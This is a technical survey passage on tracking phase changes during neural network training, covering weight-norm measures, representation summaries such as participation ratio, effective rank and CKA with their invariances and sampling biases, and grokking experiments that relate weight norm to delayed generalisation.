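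Relative update size also counts changes in the weights' length, which don't affect the output when the weights are scale-invariant. The angle between the weights before and after a step excludes these changes. Kosson and colleagues measured this angle in an image classifier and a small language model. For scale-invariant layers, it converged to the value predicted from the optimiser settings, regardless of gradient size. This supports the theory well, but it makes the angle less useful for detecting phase changes, because a quantity determined by the settings can't respond much to anything else.

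The angle between checkpoints many steps apart can distinguish steady movement from jitter, which the angle per step cannot do. Suppose each step turns the weights by 0.014 radians, as SGD does at equilibrium with $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.1$. After 100 steps, the weights have turned by about 8 degrees if the steps point in random directions, and by 81 degrees if they all point the same way. The angle between checkpoints still depends on the learning rate, however, and steady movement may be in directions that barely affect the output.

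Rescale symmetry can also affect the angle measured over a whole layer. If two ReLU units with one incoming weight each go from $(2,2)$ to $(1,4)$, and their outgoing weights change to compensate, the function stays the same but the vector of incoming weights turns by 31 degrees. Computing the angle separately for each unit's weight vector avoids this.

Another approach leaves the norm unchanged and compares the main run with a matched negative control, such as a run on random labels. The control has the same architecture, initial scale, optimiser, learning-rate schedule, weight decay and batch size. Subtracting its norm from that of the main run removes most of the schedule's contribution, but not exactly, because the norm also depends on the gradients, and fitting random labels produces different gradients from fitting data with a rule. Under SGD, the different gradients shift the equilibrium.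 Under AdamW, the noise-dominated theory predicts no difference at equilibrium, so a lasting gap would point to more consistent updates in one of the runs, though that consistency could begin well before or after any change in what the network computes.

Wen and colleagues' optimiser, Hyperball, rescales each attention and feed-forward weight matrix to its initial norm after every step. Fixing the norms need not reduce expressive power in networks with trainable normalisation gains, because the gains can absorb the missing scale. With Muon as the base optimiser, their 1.2-billion-parameter models reached losses for which AdamW would have needed 20–30% more training tokens. Because the norms of those matrices stay constant, they cannot be used to detect a phase change, which has to be found in the direction of the weights, the activations or the outputs.

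## Representation summaries: definitions, invariances and blind spots

To compute a representation summary, a researcher runs the probe set through the network at each checkpoint and records the activations of one layer. With $N$ inputs and $D$ neurons, this gives a matrix $X$ with one row per input and one column per neuron. The researcher centres it by subtracting each neuron's mean over the probe set, then computes the activation covariance

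$$C=\frac{1}{N}X^\top X .$$

The diagonal entries of $C$ are the variances of individual neurons, and the other entries show how pairs of neurons vary together. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_D$ are the variances along $D$ perpendicular directions in activation space. Many common summaries depend only on this list of eigenvalues, called the activation spectrum.

Centring matters because a neuron that has the same activation for every input does not help to tell inputs apart. Suppose two uncorrelated neurons both have variance 1, but the first has a mean of 10 and the second a mean of 0. Without centring, the eigenvalues would be 101 and 1, and the layer would appear to use one direction. With centring, both eigenvalues are 1.

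### Participation ratio and effective rank

The participation ratio is a soft count of the directions that hold a substantial share of the variance:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio is $36/18=2$ for eigenvalues (4,1,1) and $36/12=3$ for (2,2,2). Two layers with these eigenvalues have the same total variance and ordinary rank, but the first has two thirds of its variance in one direction. If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is $k$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tiny additional eigenvalue would raise the ordinary rank by one but barely change the participation ratio.

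Effective rank uses entropy instead. Dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives the shares $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$, and then

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad \text{effective rank}=e^{H}.$$

The spectral entropy $H$ is 0.87 for (4,1,1) and 1.10 for (2,2,2), so the effective ranks are 2.38 and 3. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so it gives more weight to the largest ones and never exceeds the effective rank of the same spectrum.

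Papers also call effective rank RankMe, but not all of them compute it the same way. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, take the shares from the singular values of the activation matrix, without centring it. For centred activations, these singular values are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, so the spectrum (4,1,1) becomes (2,1,1) and the effective rank rises from 2.38 to 2.83. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, use the eigenvalues themselves and would report 2.38. A difference of this size between two papers may come from the formula alone.

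A representation with a higher effective rank is not necessarily better. Garrido and colleagues used effective rank to choose settings for image models trained without labels, and found that a high rank was necessary but not sufficient for good performance. A very low rank limits a linear classifier on a layer's output, because the classifier cannot use more directions than the output spans. A high rank is not sufficient because pure noise of equal size in every direction has the highest possible effective rank.

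### Power-law decay and intrinsic dimension

In many trained networks, the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power of their position in the list, $\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$, known as αReQ, is the downward slope of the spectrum on log-log axes. A larger exponent means fewer directions dominate. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, an exact power law with $\alpha=1$ gives a participation ratio of 34, and one with $\alpha=2$ gives 2.5.

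Unlike the participation ratio, the exponent does not depend directly on layer width. With $\alpha=1$, widening the layer to 10,000 neurons raises the participation ratio from 34 to 58, while the exponent stays at 1. But the exponent is only meaningful if the spectrum follows a power law. Garrido and colleagues found a good fit for ordinary representations and a poor one for collapsed embeddings, in which many directions have almost no variance. A spectrum that stays flat and then drops sharply has no single slope, so the fitted exponent depends on which eigenvalues the researcher includes. This is a particular risk near a phase change, when the shape of the spectrum may be changing.

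Covariance measures capture only linear structure in activation space. If a layer maps its inputs evenly around a circle, the variance is equal in two directions and the participation ratio is 2, although one number, the angle, locates any point. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the points, so for a circle it is 1.

The TwoNN method estimates intrinsic dimension from each point's two nearest neighbours. Around a point in $d$ dimensions, the number of others within distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. If $\mu_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest, the mean of $\ln\mu_i$ is $1/d$, which gives the estimate

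$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_i\ln\mu_i}.$$

An average of 0.5 for $\ln\mu_i$ therefore means about two dimensions. According to Chun and colleagues, this kind of estimate depends less on sample size than covariance measures do, but it is often very sensitive to noise. It uses only the shortest distances, which small random disturbances affect most.

The formula also assumes that the points are a random sample, an assumption that can fail for modular arithmetic. If a layer placed the 113 numbers in Nanda and colleagues' task evenly around a circle, each number's two nearest neighbours would be equally far away. Each $\ln\mu_i$ would be zero and the estimate would be infinite.

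### Linear CKA and Procrustes distance

The measures above describe one checkpoint at a time. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the centred activations at two checkpoints on the same probe set. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define its linear version as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

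where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator sums the squared dot products between every neuron at one checkpoint and every neuron at the other. It equals a comparison between two $N\times N$ tables, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which record how similar each pair of inputs is at each checkpoint. CKA is 1 when the two tables are proportional, and 0 when every neuron at one checkpoint is uncorrelated with every neuron at the other.

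Procrustes distance instead rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what remains:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. If the activations simply grow tenfold between checkpoints, this distance is nine times the original $\lVert X\rVert_F$. An angular version removes that effect by dividing out both norms:

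$$\theta(X,Y)=\arccos\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\lVert Y\rVert_F}.$$

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) proves that both versions are true distances, so the direct distance between two checkpoints is never greater than the total distance through a third. $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ breaks this rule. If CKA is 0.87 between checkpoints A and B and also between B and C, it can be about 0.5 between A and C. $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ is then about 0.5 from A to C, although the two steps add up to only 0.26. The arccosine of CKA follows the rule because it is the angle between the two similarity tables.

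A true distance is useful for tracking a training run. If the angles between successive checkpoints add up to far more than the angle between the first and last, the representation has mostly moved back and forth or wandered. If the sum is nearly equal to that angle, the representation has moved steadily in one direction.

An older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds combinations of neurons at one checkpoint that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations at another, then averages the correlations. Unlike CKA, it gives a combination with tiny variance as much weight as one with large variance.

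### What rotation invariance buys

Rotating the axes of activation space replaces $X$ with $XQ$ and the covariance $C$ with $Q^\top CQ$, which has the same eigenvalues. The spectral summaries therefore don't change under rotation, and neither do CKA and Procrustes distance. A researcher can use them without knowing which neurons or directions encode the solution.

Rotation invariance gives representation summaries no advantage over a layer's weight norm. That norm is the Frobenius norm of the weight matrix, which is also rotation invariant, since $\lVert WQ\rVert_F=\lVert W\rVert_F$ for any rotation $Q$. Representation summaries improve on the weight norm in two other ways.

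The participation ratio and effective rank don't depend on the overall scale of the activations. If all activations grow tenfold, the eigenvalues (4, 1, 1) become (400, 100, 100), but the participation ratio is still 2 and the effective rank still 2.38. So if a ReLU network without biases becomes more confident because all its weights grow by the same factor, its weight norm rises while both summaries stay the same.

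Representation summaries also measure how the weights affect actual inputs. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 5 on an input feature that is always zero. The weight adds 25 to the squared norm but doesn't affect the activations. Its loss gradient is zero, so only weight decay shrinks it. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=1$, its contribution to the squared norm falls from 25 to about 9 in 500 steps. This lowers the weight norm without changing the activations. A weight-spectrum measure can also change, even though it divides out overall scale.

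The table shows which transformations of a layer's activations leave each measure unchanged. For the weight norm, the transformation acts on the weights that produce the activations. For measures that compare two checkpoints, it acts on the activations of only one.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Per-neuron scaling | General invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius weight norm | same | changes | changes | changes |
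| Participation ratio, effective rank, αReQ | same | same | changes | changes |
| Ordinary rank | same | same | same | same |
| Intrinsic dimension, true value | same | same | same | same |
| Intrinsic dimension, TwoNN estimate | same | same | can change | can change |
| Linear CKA | same | same | changes | changes |
| Procrustes distance | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Angular Procrustes distance | same | same | changes | changes |
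| CCA | same | same | same | same |

### Rescaling individual neurons

The column for per-neuron scaling shows a problem, because ReLU networks can rescale individual neurons without changing their function. For example, a layer with two uncorrelated neurons of variance 1 has a participation ratio of 2. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 leaves the network's function unchanged, but the variances become 9 and 1. The participation ratio then falls to $100/82=1.22$, and the effective rank falls from 2 to 1.38. Even CKA between the two versions is only 0.78.

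Weight decay can produce such a shift during training, just as it can change a norm, without changing what the network computes. In the earlier example of rescale symmetry, it moved a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights from $(1,6)$ to $(\sqrt6,\sqrt6)$. The unit's contribution to the network's output stayed the same, but the variance of its activation increased by a factor of 6. If the neighbouring unit was already balanced and both activations started with variance 1, the participation ratio falls from 2 to 1.32.

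A measure unaffected by both rotation and per-neuron scaling would avoid this, but Kornblith and colleagues show that it would discard too much information. Any invertible linear map is a rotation, followed by a scaling of each axis, followed by another rotation (or reflection), so the measure would be unaffected by every such map. These maps can turn any full-rank covariance into any other, so a covariance summary with this property could measure only the ordinary rank.

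Measures that compare checkpoints have a similar limit. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score to every representation whose rank equals the number of probe inputs, which is possible only when the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With 500 probe inputs and 1,000 neurons, CCA could not distinguish a trained layer from a random one if both had rank 500.

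Researchers disagree about whether a representation summary should be invariant to all invertible linear maps. Raghu and colleagues argue that it should, because the next layer can undo any such map. Kornblith and colleagues answer that these maps can change how a network trains, since gradient descent learns first from the directions with the most variance. Networks trained from different seeds also develop similar directions of large variance, which would be surprising if scale carried no information. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation is an invertible linear map that changes a network's behaviour.

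In ReLU layers, standardising each neuron to variance 1 removes the effect of per-neuron scaling but makes the result depend on the choice of axes. Multiplying each neuron's activations by the norm of its outgoing weights also removes the effect, because the two scalings cancel, but it has the same drawback and needs the weights as well as the activations. For comparing representations, the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists versions of CKA and Procrustes distance that Godfrey and colleagues designed for the symmetries of ReLU layers. A researcher with saved checkpoints can at least compute a summary with and without standardisation. If only the raw version changes at the supposed transition, rescaling is a likely explanation.

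### When features change and the spectrum does not

The main blind spot of single-checkpoint summaries is what each direction represents, because the spectrum only shows how much variance the direction has. Suppose a layer in the modular addition network represents a number $a$ with four neurons, which compute the sine and cosine of $w_ka$ at frequencies $k=14$ and $k=41$. Over all 113 numbers these waves are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the participation ratio is 4. If the network replaces frequency 14 with frequency 35, half of the representation changes, but the eigenvalues stay the same, and so does every function of them, including the participation ratio and effective rank.

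Linear CKA between the two checkpoints is 0.5 because they share only two of the four waves. If a network replaced features that identify individual training examples with equally large features that support the general rule, the spectral summaries could stay flat throughout the phase change while CKA fell.

The drop in CKA depends on the variance of the feature that changed. In a layer with covariance eigenvalues (4,1,1), replacing the feature of variance 4 with an unrelated one of the same variance lowers CKA from 1 to $2/18=0.11$, while replacing a feature of variance 1 lowers it only to $17/18=0.94$. CKA weights features by the square of their variance. The angular Procrustes distance weights them by variance, so it is more sensitive to changes in low-variance features. When a feature of variance 1 is replaced, the Procrustes angle is 34 degrees, compared with 19 degrees for the arccosine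 of CKA. Both measures could still miss a new feature that matters for the output but has little variance.

CKA also does not identify what changed, because it reduces a $D\times D$ table of relationships to one number. Replacing a feature with a useful one, a useless one or random noise gives the same 0.11, as long as the replacement has the same variance and is uncorrelated with the old features. To identify the new feature, a researcher has to test candidates, for example by checking how well the activations predict a particular Fourier wave. Choosing those candidates again requires knowledge of the task.

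A fall in CKA also does not always mean that the network's function changed, as the rescaled ReLU neuron showed. The size of the fall depends partly on how far the network moved between checkpoints. Doubling the spacing usually lowers CKA, and lowering the learning rate usually raises it. A learning-rate schedule can therefore create a trend in CKA between successive checkpoints, much as it does in relative update size. Comparing each checkpoint with the final one avoids the dependence on spacing but is only possible once the run is over.

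Recurrent networks are also hard to compare because they process an input over many time steps, and two networks can pass through similar activations but move through them in different ways. Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, trained 72 recurrent networks per condition on a task composed of simpler ones. Networks that had practised more of the components should have ended up more similar to those trained freely on the whole task. A measure built to compare dynamics recovered this order, but CKA and Procrustes distance did not. The three measures had differed only slightly on simulated signals, so good results on simple tests did not guarantee success on trained networks.

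### Estimation from a finite probe set

After centring, $N$ inputs give at most $N-1$ nonzero eigenvalues, so a small probe set limits every spectral count. The bias begins well before that limit. If $x$ and $x'$ are the centred activations for two independently chosen inputs, then

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\left[(x\cdot x')^2\right]}.$$

The participation ratio is high when different inputs usually have nearly perpendicular activations. But the ordinary estimate averages the denominator over all pairs in the probe set, including each input paired with itself. These self-pairs are far larger than the rest. When activation vectors have similar lengths and the dimension is large, the result is

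$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{estimated}}}\approx\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

With 100 inputs, a layer whose true participation ratio is 200 gives an estimate of 67. If the true value doubles to 400, the estimate rises only to 80. A small probe set therefore shrinks changes in the estimate as well as lowering its value, and using the same inputs at every checkpoint does not fix this. With 10,000 inputs, the same doubling would raise the estimate from 196 to 385.

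Chun and colleagues correct the bias by averaging only over distinct inputs in both the numerator and the denominator. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Their general formula also has a $1/Q$ term for the number of neurons recorded, which neuroscientists need because they record only a small sample of a brain region. In an artificial network, a researcher can usually save the whole layer and correct only for the inputs. In modular addition, the probe set can include all 12,769 possible pairs, which leaves no sampling error to correct.

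Effective rank has the same problem. For outputs with 2,048 dimensions, Garrido and colleagues needed about 10,000 images to reach 95% of the final value, and used 25,600 in practice. In language models, the number of independent inputs can be much smaller than the number of tokens. Ten thousand positions from twenty documents share topics and vocabulary, so they may cover far less of activation space than ten thousand positions from separate texts.

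Ordinary CKA is biased upwards when the probe set is small. For two unrelated representations that both have participation ratio $\gamma$, its value on $N$ inputs is roughly $\gamma/(N+\gamma)$ instead of zero. With $\gamma=200$, this is 0.67 on 100 inputs and 0.02 on 10,000. CKA can therefore rise because the representations' dimension has risen, even if they are no more similar. The usual correction, which Song and colleagues introduced, removes the terms that pair an input with itself.

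This correction does not account for missing neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that it underestimates CKA when only a separate sample of neurons is available from each representation. For two perfectly aligned representations with participation ratio 200, recording 100 neurons from each would give a CKA of about 0.33. The paper's estimator corrects for the sampling of both inputs and neurons. The problem matters most when researchers save a random subset of neurons to reduce storage and then compare different runs.

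Procrustes distances also need large samples. When Williams and colleagues compared two image classifiers, the angular distance was still rising at 10,000 inputs, the full test set. A version that preserves the spatial layout of convolutional layers levelled off with fewer inputs. A simple check is to shuffle the order of the inputs at one checkpoint and recompute the measure, as Klabunde and colleagues do for Procrustes distance. This gives the value expected for unrelated representations at the same sample size and dimension.

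### Outliers, probe inputs and layers

A few very large activations can dominate the covariance even when the probe set is large. Klabunde and colleagues note that language models such as BERT often have a few dimensions with much higher means and variances than the rest. Centring removes the high means but not the high variances.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 directions of variance 1 and one of variance 1,000. Its participation ratio is 4.0, and it stays at 4.0 if the 1,000 smaller directions collapse into 500 directions of variance 2. The effective rank falls from 63 to 45. Standardising the neurons or removing the largest direction before computing the participation ratio would make the change obvious, but the researcher has to choose and report this step before looking for a transition.

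A single unusual input can have a similar effect. In a layer with 100 uncorrelated neurons of variance 1, measured on 10,000 inputs, moving one input to about 100 times the typical distance from the centre reduces the participation ratio from 100 to about 4 and CKA with the original activations to about 0.1. Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment in which Davari and colleagues brought CKA between two identical representations almost to zero in this way, without making the classes any harder to separate. An abrupt change in either measure is more convincing if it remains after the researcher removes the most extreme inputs.

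The choice of probe inputs affects the value of a summary and sometimes its interpretation. Garrido and colleagues found that effective rank was about 50% lower on other image datasets than on the training dataset, but the ordering of models stayed almost the same, with correlations above 0.99. Li and colleagues used the last-token activations from 15,000 text sequences and report that their trends over pretraining held across sample sizes, sequence lengths, datasets and layers. Trends therefore seem more robust than absolute values, although neither result rules out a change that appears only on particular inputs. For example, if a network learns a rule for dates, a probe set with no dates may not reveal the change.

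Similarity among the inputs can also inflate CKA, because early layers tend to preserve which inputs resemble each other, whatever the network has learned. According to Klabunde and colleagues, *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) showed that two random networks can have higher CKA than two networks trained on the same task. The paper's correction uses regression to remove the part of the similarity table that the inputs explain, and it preserves CKA's invariance to rotation and uniform scaling.

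A representation summary can also fail to distinguish networks that rely on different features when those features occur together in the inputs. In photographs of faces, a network that relies on hair and one that relies on eyes can look alike because nearly every face has both. In grokking, a probe set made only of training examples might fail to separate memorised answers from a general rule, since both give the right output on those examples. Measuring the summary separately on training and held-out inputs is a sensible precaution.

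The choice of layer matters because a network's behaviour can change when only some of its layers do. If two checkpoints give different outputs on the probe set, the activations must differ in at least one layer, unless the final readout accounts for the whole difference. A flat curve in one layer therefore does not show that the network has stayed the same. But checking many layers with many measures makes a chance jump near the transition more likely. No similarity measure is a safe default, since none did well across all tests and types of model in a benchmark that Klabunde and colleagues discuss.

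### Activation spectra and weight spectra

The effective rank of a weight matrix and that of the activations it produces can be very different. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and inputs of covariance $C_{\text{in}}$, the output covariance is

$$C_{\text{out}}=W C_{\text{in}}W^\top .$$

If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the eigenvalues of $C_{\text{out}}$ are proportional to the squared singular values of $W$, so the two spectra carry the same information. Otherwise they can differ. For example, if $W$ is the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix, its singular values are equal and its effective rank is 2. If the inputs have variances 9 and 1, the outputs do too, and their participation ratio is 1.22. A change in an earlier layer can therefore alter the activation spectrum while $W$ stays fixed. $W$ can also change in directions in which the inputs have no component, which affects its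 spectrum but not the activations.

The token embedding matrix is an exception. It has one row for each token, and the network represents a token by looking up its row. If the probe set contains every token exactly once, the activation matrix is the embedding matrix, except that centring subtracts the average row from every row. The two spectra are then nearly the same, provided the average row is small and the researcher squares the singular values of both matrices or neither.

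This agreement holds well for modular arithmetic, where all the numbers occur equally often. In ordinary text, a few tokens make up a large share of the probe set, so their rows get more weight in the activation covariance. The agreement also ends once the network adds position information, normalises the embeddings or mixes tokens through attention. An effective rank reported for the embedding of a modular addition network is therefore both a weight-spectrum measure and a representation summary, but it does not describe the deeper layers.

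## Weight norms in grokking experiments

The weight norm is most likely to work as a detector in grokking experiments. Many of the networks have no normalisation layers, so the size of their weights affects what they compute. The learning rate and weight decay usually stay constant, which removes the most obvious confounders. In many runs, the norm also falls during the long plateau before test accuracy rises.

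### Grokking as a slow drift in norm

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) made the original argument linking grokking to weight norm. It compared training and test loss at different weight norms. Training loss is typically L-shaped, high at very small norms and low at all larger ones. Test loss is U-shaped and low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data while its norm is still above that range, so its test loss is high. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights, and the network generalises when its norm reaches the middle range.

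If decay is the only thing changing the norm after memorisation, the norm falls exponentially from its starting value $\lVert w_0\rVert$. The time it takes to reach a generalising norm $w_c$ is then

$$t=\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{\lVert w_0\rVert}{w_c}.$$

With a learning rate of $\eta=0.001$ and weight decay of $\lambda=1$, a network that starts at three times the generalising norm takes about 1,100 steps to reach that norm. Halving the weight decay doubles the number of steps. *Omnigrok* also induced grokking on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by enlarging the initial weights.

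The results in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) fit this formula well for one type of network. Manir and Rupa trained networks on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the pairs, and measured the delay between 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy. For a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a stack of fully connected layers) trained with SGD, the mean delay was 220,000 steps at $\lambda=0.0001$, 45,333 at 0.0005 and 25,333 at 0.001. Multiplying each delay by its $\lambda$ gives 22, 23 and 25, so the delay was almost inversely proportional to weight decay, though each mean comes from only three seeds. A transformer trained with AdamW did not follow this pattern. Its mean delay was 35,333 steps at $\lambda=0.5$, 65,333 at 2 and 24,000 at 5.

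Manir and Rupa also recorded the root-mean-square weight in six configurations, running each once. The five networks of width 512 reached 99% test accuracy when it was between 0.016 and 0.025, although their delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. A network of width 256 reached that accuracy at 0.070. Manir and Rupa conclude that width sets a threshold for the norm, while other choices determine how quickly the network reaches it.

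The main example compares two activation functions, ReLU and the smoother GELU. The two networks grokked at almost the same norm, 0.0219 and 0.0225, but the ReLU network took 6.9 times as long. However, the runs also differed in weight decay. A GELU run with the same decay as the ReLU run took 54,000 steps, so the ReLU network took only 3.3 times as long. The norm at onset in that run was 0.0236, still close to the other two.

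This is weaker evidence for prediction than it seems, because Manir and Rupa measured the norm at onset but did not use it to forecast onset. In all six runs, the norm fell quickly and then flattened, and grokking came near the bottom of the curve. Where the curve is flat, the norm is nearly the same at steps that are far apart, so similar values at onset are little help in predicting when grokking will happen. An alarm set to go off when the norm fell to 0.0219, the average at onset for the five wider networks, would have gone off after onset or not at all in three of them. It would have gone off before onset in the transformer with $\lambda=5$, which grokked at 0.016.

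Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found a much more consistent norm at the onset of grokking, which they defined as 90% test accuracy. They trained a two-layer MLP without normalisation on modular addition, using AdamW and the whole training set at each step. With modulus 59, the total norm at onset stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training share rose from 30% to 65%. In another comparison, with $\lambda=3$, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the time to grok sevenfold but the norm at onset by less than 1%. The random-walk formula for AdamW predicts a 3.2-fold change in norm, so it does not describe how the norm at onset depends on the learning rate.

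The norm at onset did change with weight decay, from 63 at $\lambda=0.3$ to 49 at $\lambda=3$, and with the modulus, from 42 for modulus 29 to 67 for modulus 97. A researcher could therefore reuse a threshold at a different learning rate, but would have to measure it again for a different weight decay or task size. The norm fell only from 55.0 to 54.2 while test accuracy rose from 80% to 95%. Because it has no abrupt change that marks the transition, a researcher would need a threshold from an earlier run to locate the transition from the norm.

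Truong and colleagues then held the norm fixed by rescaling all the weights after every step. Networks grokked at every norm from 15% below the usual value to 30% above it, so grokking does not require reaching a particular norm. But the median time to grok rose from 1,492 steps at the lowest norm to 27,925 at the highest. Over most of this range, a 10% higher norm roughly doubled the time. The norm therefore affects how long grokking takes in these networks but does not trigger it. By contrast, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) concludes from its own norm-control experiment that spectral entropy is the more direct cause of the delay.

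Normalisation weakens the relationship between weight norm and the timing of grokking. In a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm, the total norm at onset varied by 15–17% across different shares of data used for training. The norm of the unembedding, the matrix that produces the output scores after the last normalisation, varied by only 3–5%, so it is a better quantity to log than the total norm in a normalised network. Its effect on timing was still weak, as holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed changed the delay by at most a factor of about two. When Truong and colleagues removed LayerNorm, the strong effect of the total norm returned.

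### The drift account beyond arithmetic

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, extend the drift account to networks that first learn a shortcut, a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. If $V_{\text{sc}}$ is the squared norm of the shortcut solution and $V_{\text{st}}$ that of the solution based on the real features, their law for the delay is

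$$T=\Theta\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{V_{\text{sc}}}{V_{\text{st}}}\right).$$

The contraction rate $\gamma$ is $\eta\lambda$ for SGD. The $\Theta$ in the law omits constant factors, so the law predicts how the delay scales but not the number of steps. Grokking is the special case in which the shortcut is memorisation.

The law requires the shortcut to have the larger norm. Truong and Truong state this in their definitions, but in one of their arguments for why training finds the shortcut first, they assume that it has the smaller norm. Their claim that a network learns the shortcut first therefore needs support from the experiments.

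They scored six predictions on four kinds of data. Their separation score measures how cleanly the norm distinguishes the two solutions, where 1 is a clean separation.

| Data | Shortcut | Predictions met | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | memorised answers | 6 of 6 | about 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of objects | coloured border added to each image | 5 of 6 | 0.5–0.7 |
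| CelebA, photographs of faces | blond hair, when the task is to detect smiling | 4 of 6 | −0.11 |
| Waterbirds, photographs of birds | land or water in the background | 2 of 6 | about 0 |

The modular arithmetic results come from a companion paper. The counts are also rough, because the discussion of Waterbirds gives 1 of 4 instead of 2 of 6, and clean separation is itself one of the six predictions.

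Only the prediction that stronger weight decay leaves a smaller final norm held on all four datasets, and it would usually hold whatever the network had learned. The prediction that the delay is inversely proportional to $\lambda$ held only on modular arithmetic. CelebA met four predictions even though it had no delayed transition to predict. The declining scores therefore suggest that the norm is informative about timing when the early and late solutions have clearly different sizes. On natural images, the two solutions can share many features, and a researcher would not usually know their norms in advance.

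Even the CIFAR-10 results are less favourable than 5 of 6 suggests. Truong and Truong tested the networks on images without borders to see whether they had learned the objects. In the small network, the norms kept growing in the runs with the weakest decay, and those runs reached 58–69% accuracy. The runs with moderate decay showed the predicted rise and fall in norm but reached only 55–58%.

A comparison of normalisation layers in a larger network, ResNet-18, also shows that nearly identical falls in norm can accompany very different learning. With batch normalisation, the squared norm fell by 66% from its peak and accuracy on borderless images was 78.1%. With group normalisation, which normalises each image separately, the squared norm fell by 67% but accuracy was only 50.5%. The comparison used one seed.

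### Transitions caused by regularisation

Subtracting the effect of weight decay from a norm makes sense only if that effect is separate from the phase change. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, describe transitions that regularisation itself produces. They add an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the squared weight norm, to the network's error $E$:

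$$L=E+\beta\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose one solution has error $E_1$ and norm $r_1$, and another has a higher error $E_2$ but a smaller norm $r_2$. Their losses are equal when

$$\beta_c=\frac{E_2-E_1}{r_1^2-r_2^2}.$$

If the errors are 0.1 and 0.4 and the squared norms are 50 and 20, then $\beta_c=0.01$. The second solution has the lower loss only when $\beta$ is above this value. A small increase in $\beta$ can therefore make the network switch to the second solution, with its norm dropping from 7.1 to 4.5. In practice, the switch usually happens at a somewhat higher $\beta$, because training can stay near the first solution for a while.

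Ersoy and colleagues trained a small MNIST classifier to convergence, raised $\beta$ slightly, and repeated this many times. They found five large transitions, and at each one the network stopped recognising particular digits. Three networks with different starting weights gave indistinguishable curves, and the transitions occurred at the same values of $\beta$ when the learning rate was ten times higher.

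In this experiment, the jump in norm is part of the change in what the network can do, so correcting the norm for regularisation would also remove the signal. But the transitions appear across a series of converged networks as the penalty rises, and the experiment does not establish that a network trained with constant weight decay passes through the same series. The experiment is most relevant to runs in which the researcher changes the weight decay partway through.

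### Grokking while the norm rises

The drift account does not easily explain networks that grok while their norm increases. According to Truong and colleagues, Golechha (2024) observed this on MNIST and on IMDb film reviews without weight decay, and concluded that weight norms correlate with grokking but do not cause it. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that norms also rose continuously without weight decay in networks that later generalised on modular arithmetic.

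Grokking therefore does not always require a falling norm, although the modular addition networks of Nanda and colleagues did need regularisation. Without weight decay, excluded loss did not rise in those networks, which suggests they never began to learn the general algorithm.

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* follows networks for much longer after they grok. Prakash and Martin trained a three-layer MLP on 1,000 MNIST images, 100 per digit, and a small transformer on modular addition. They multiplied the MNIST network's initial weights by 8 and, in the main runs, used no weight decay. In these runs, the network's test accuracy began to rise after about 100,000 steps and peaked at around a million, while its weight norm increased. This is at odds with the drift account, in which such a network starts with weights that are too large and has no decay to shrink them.

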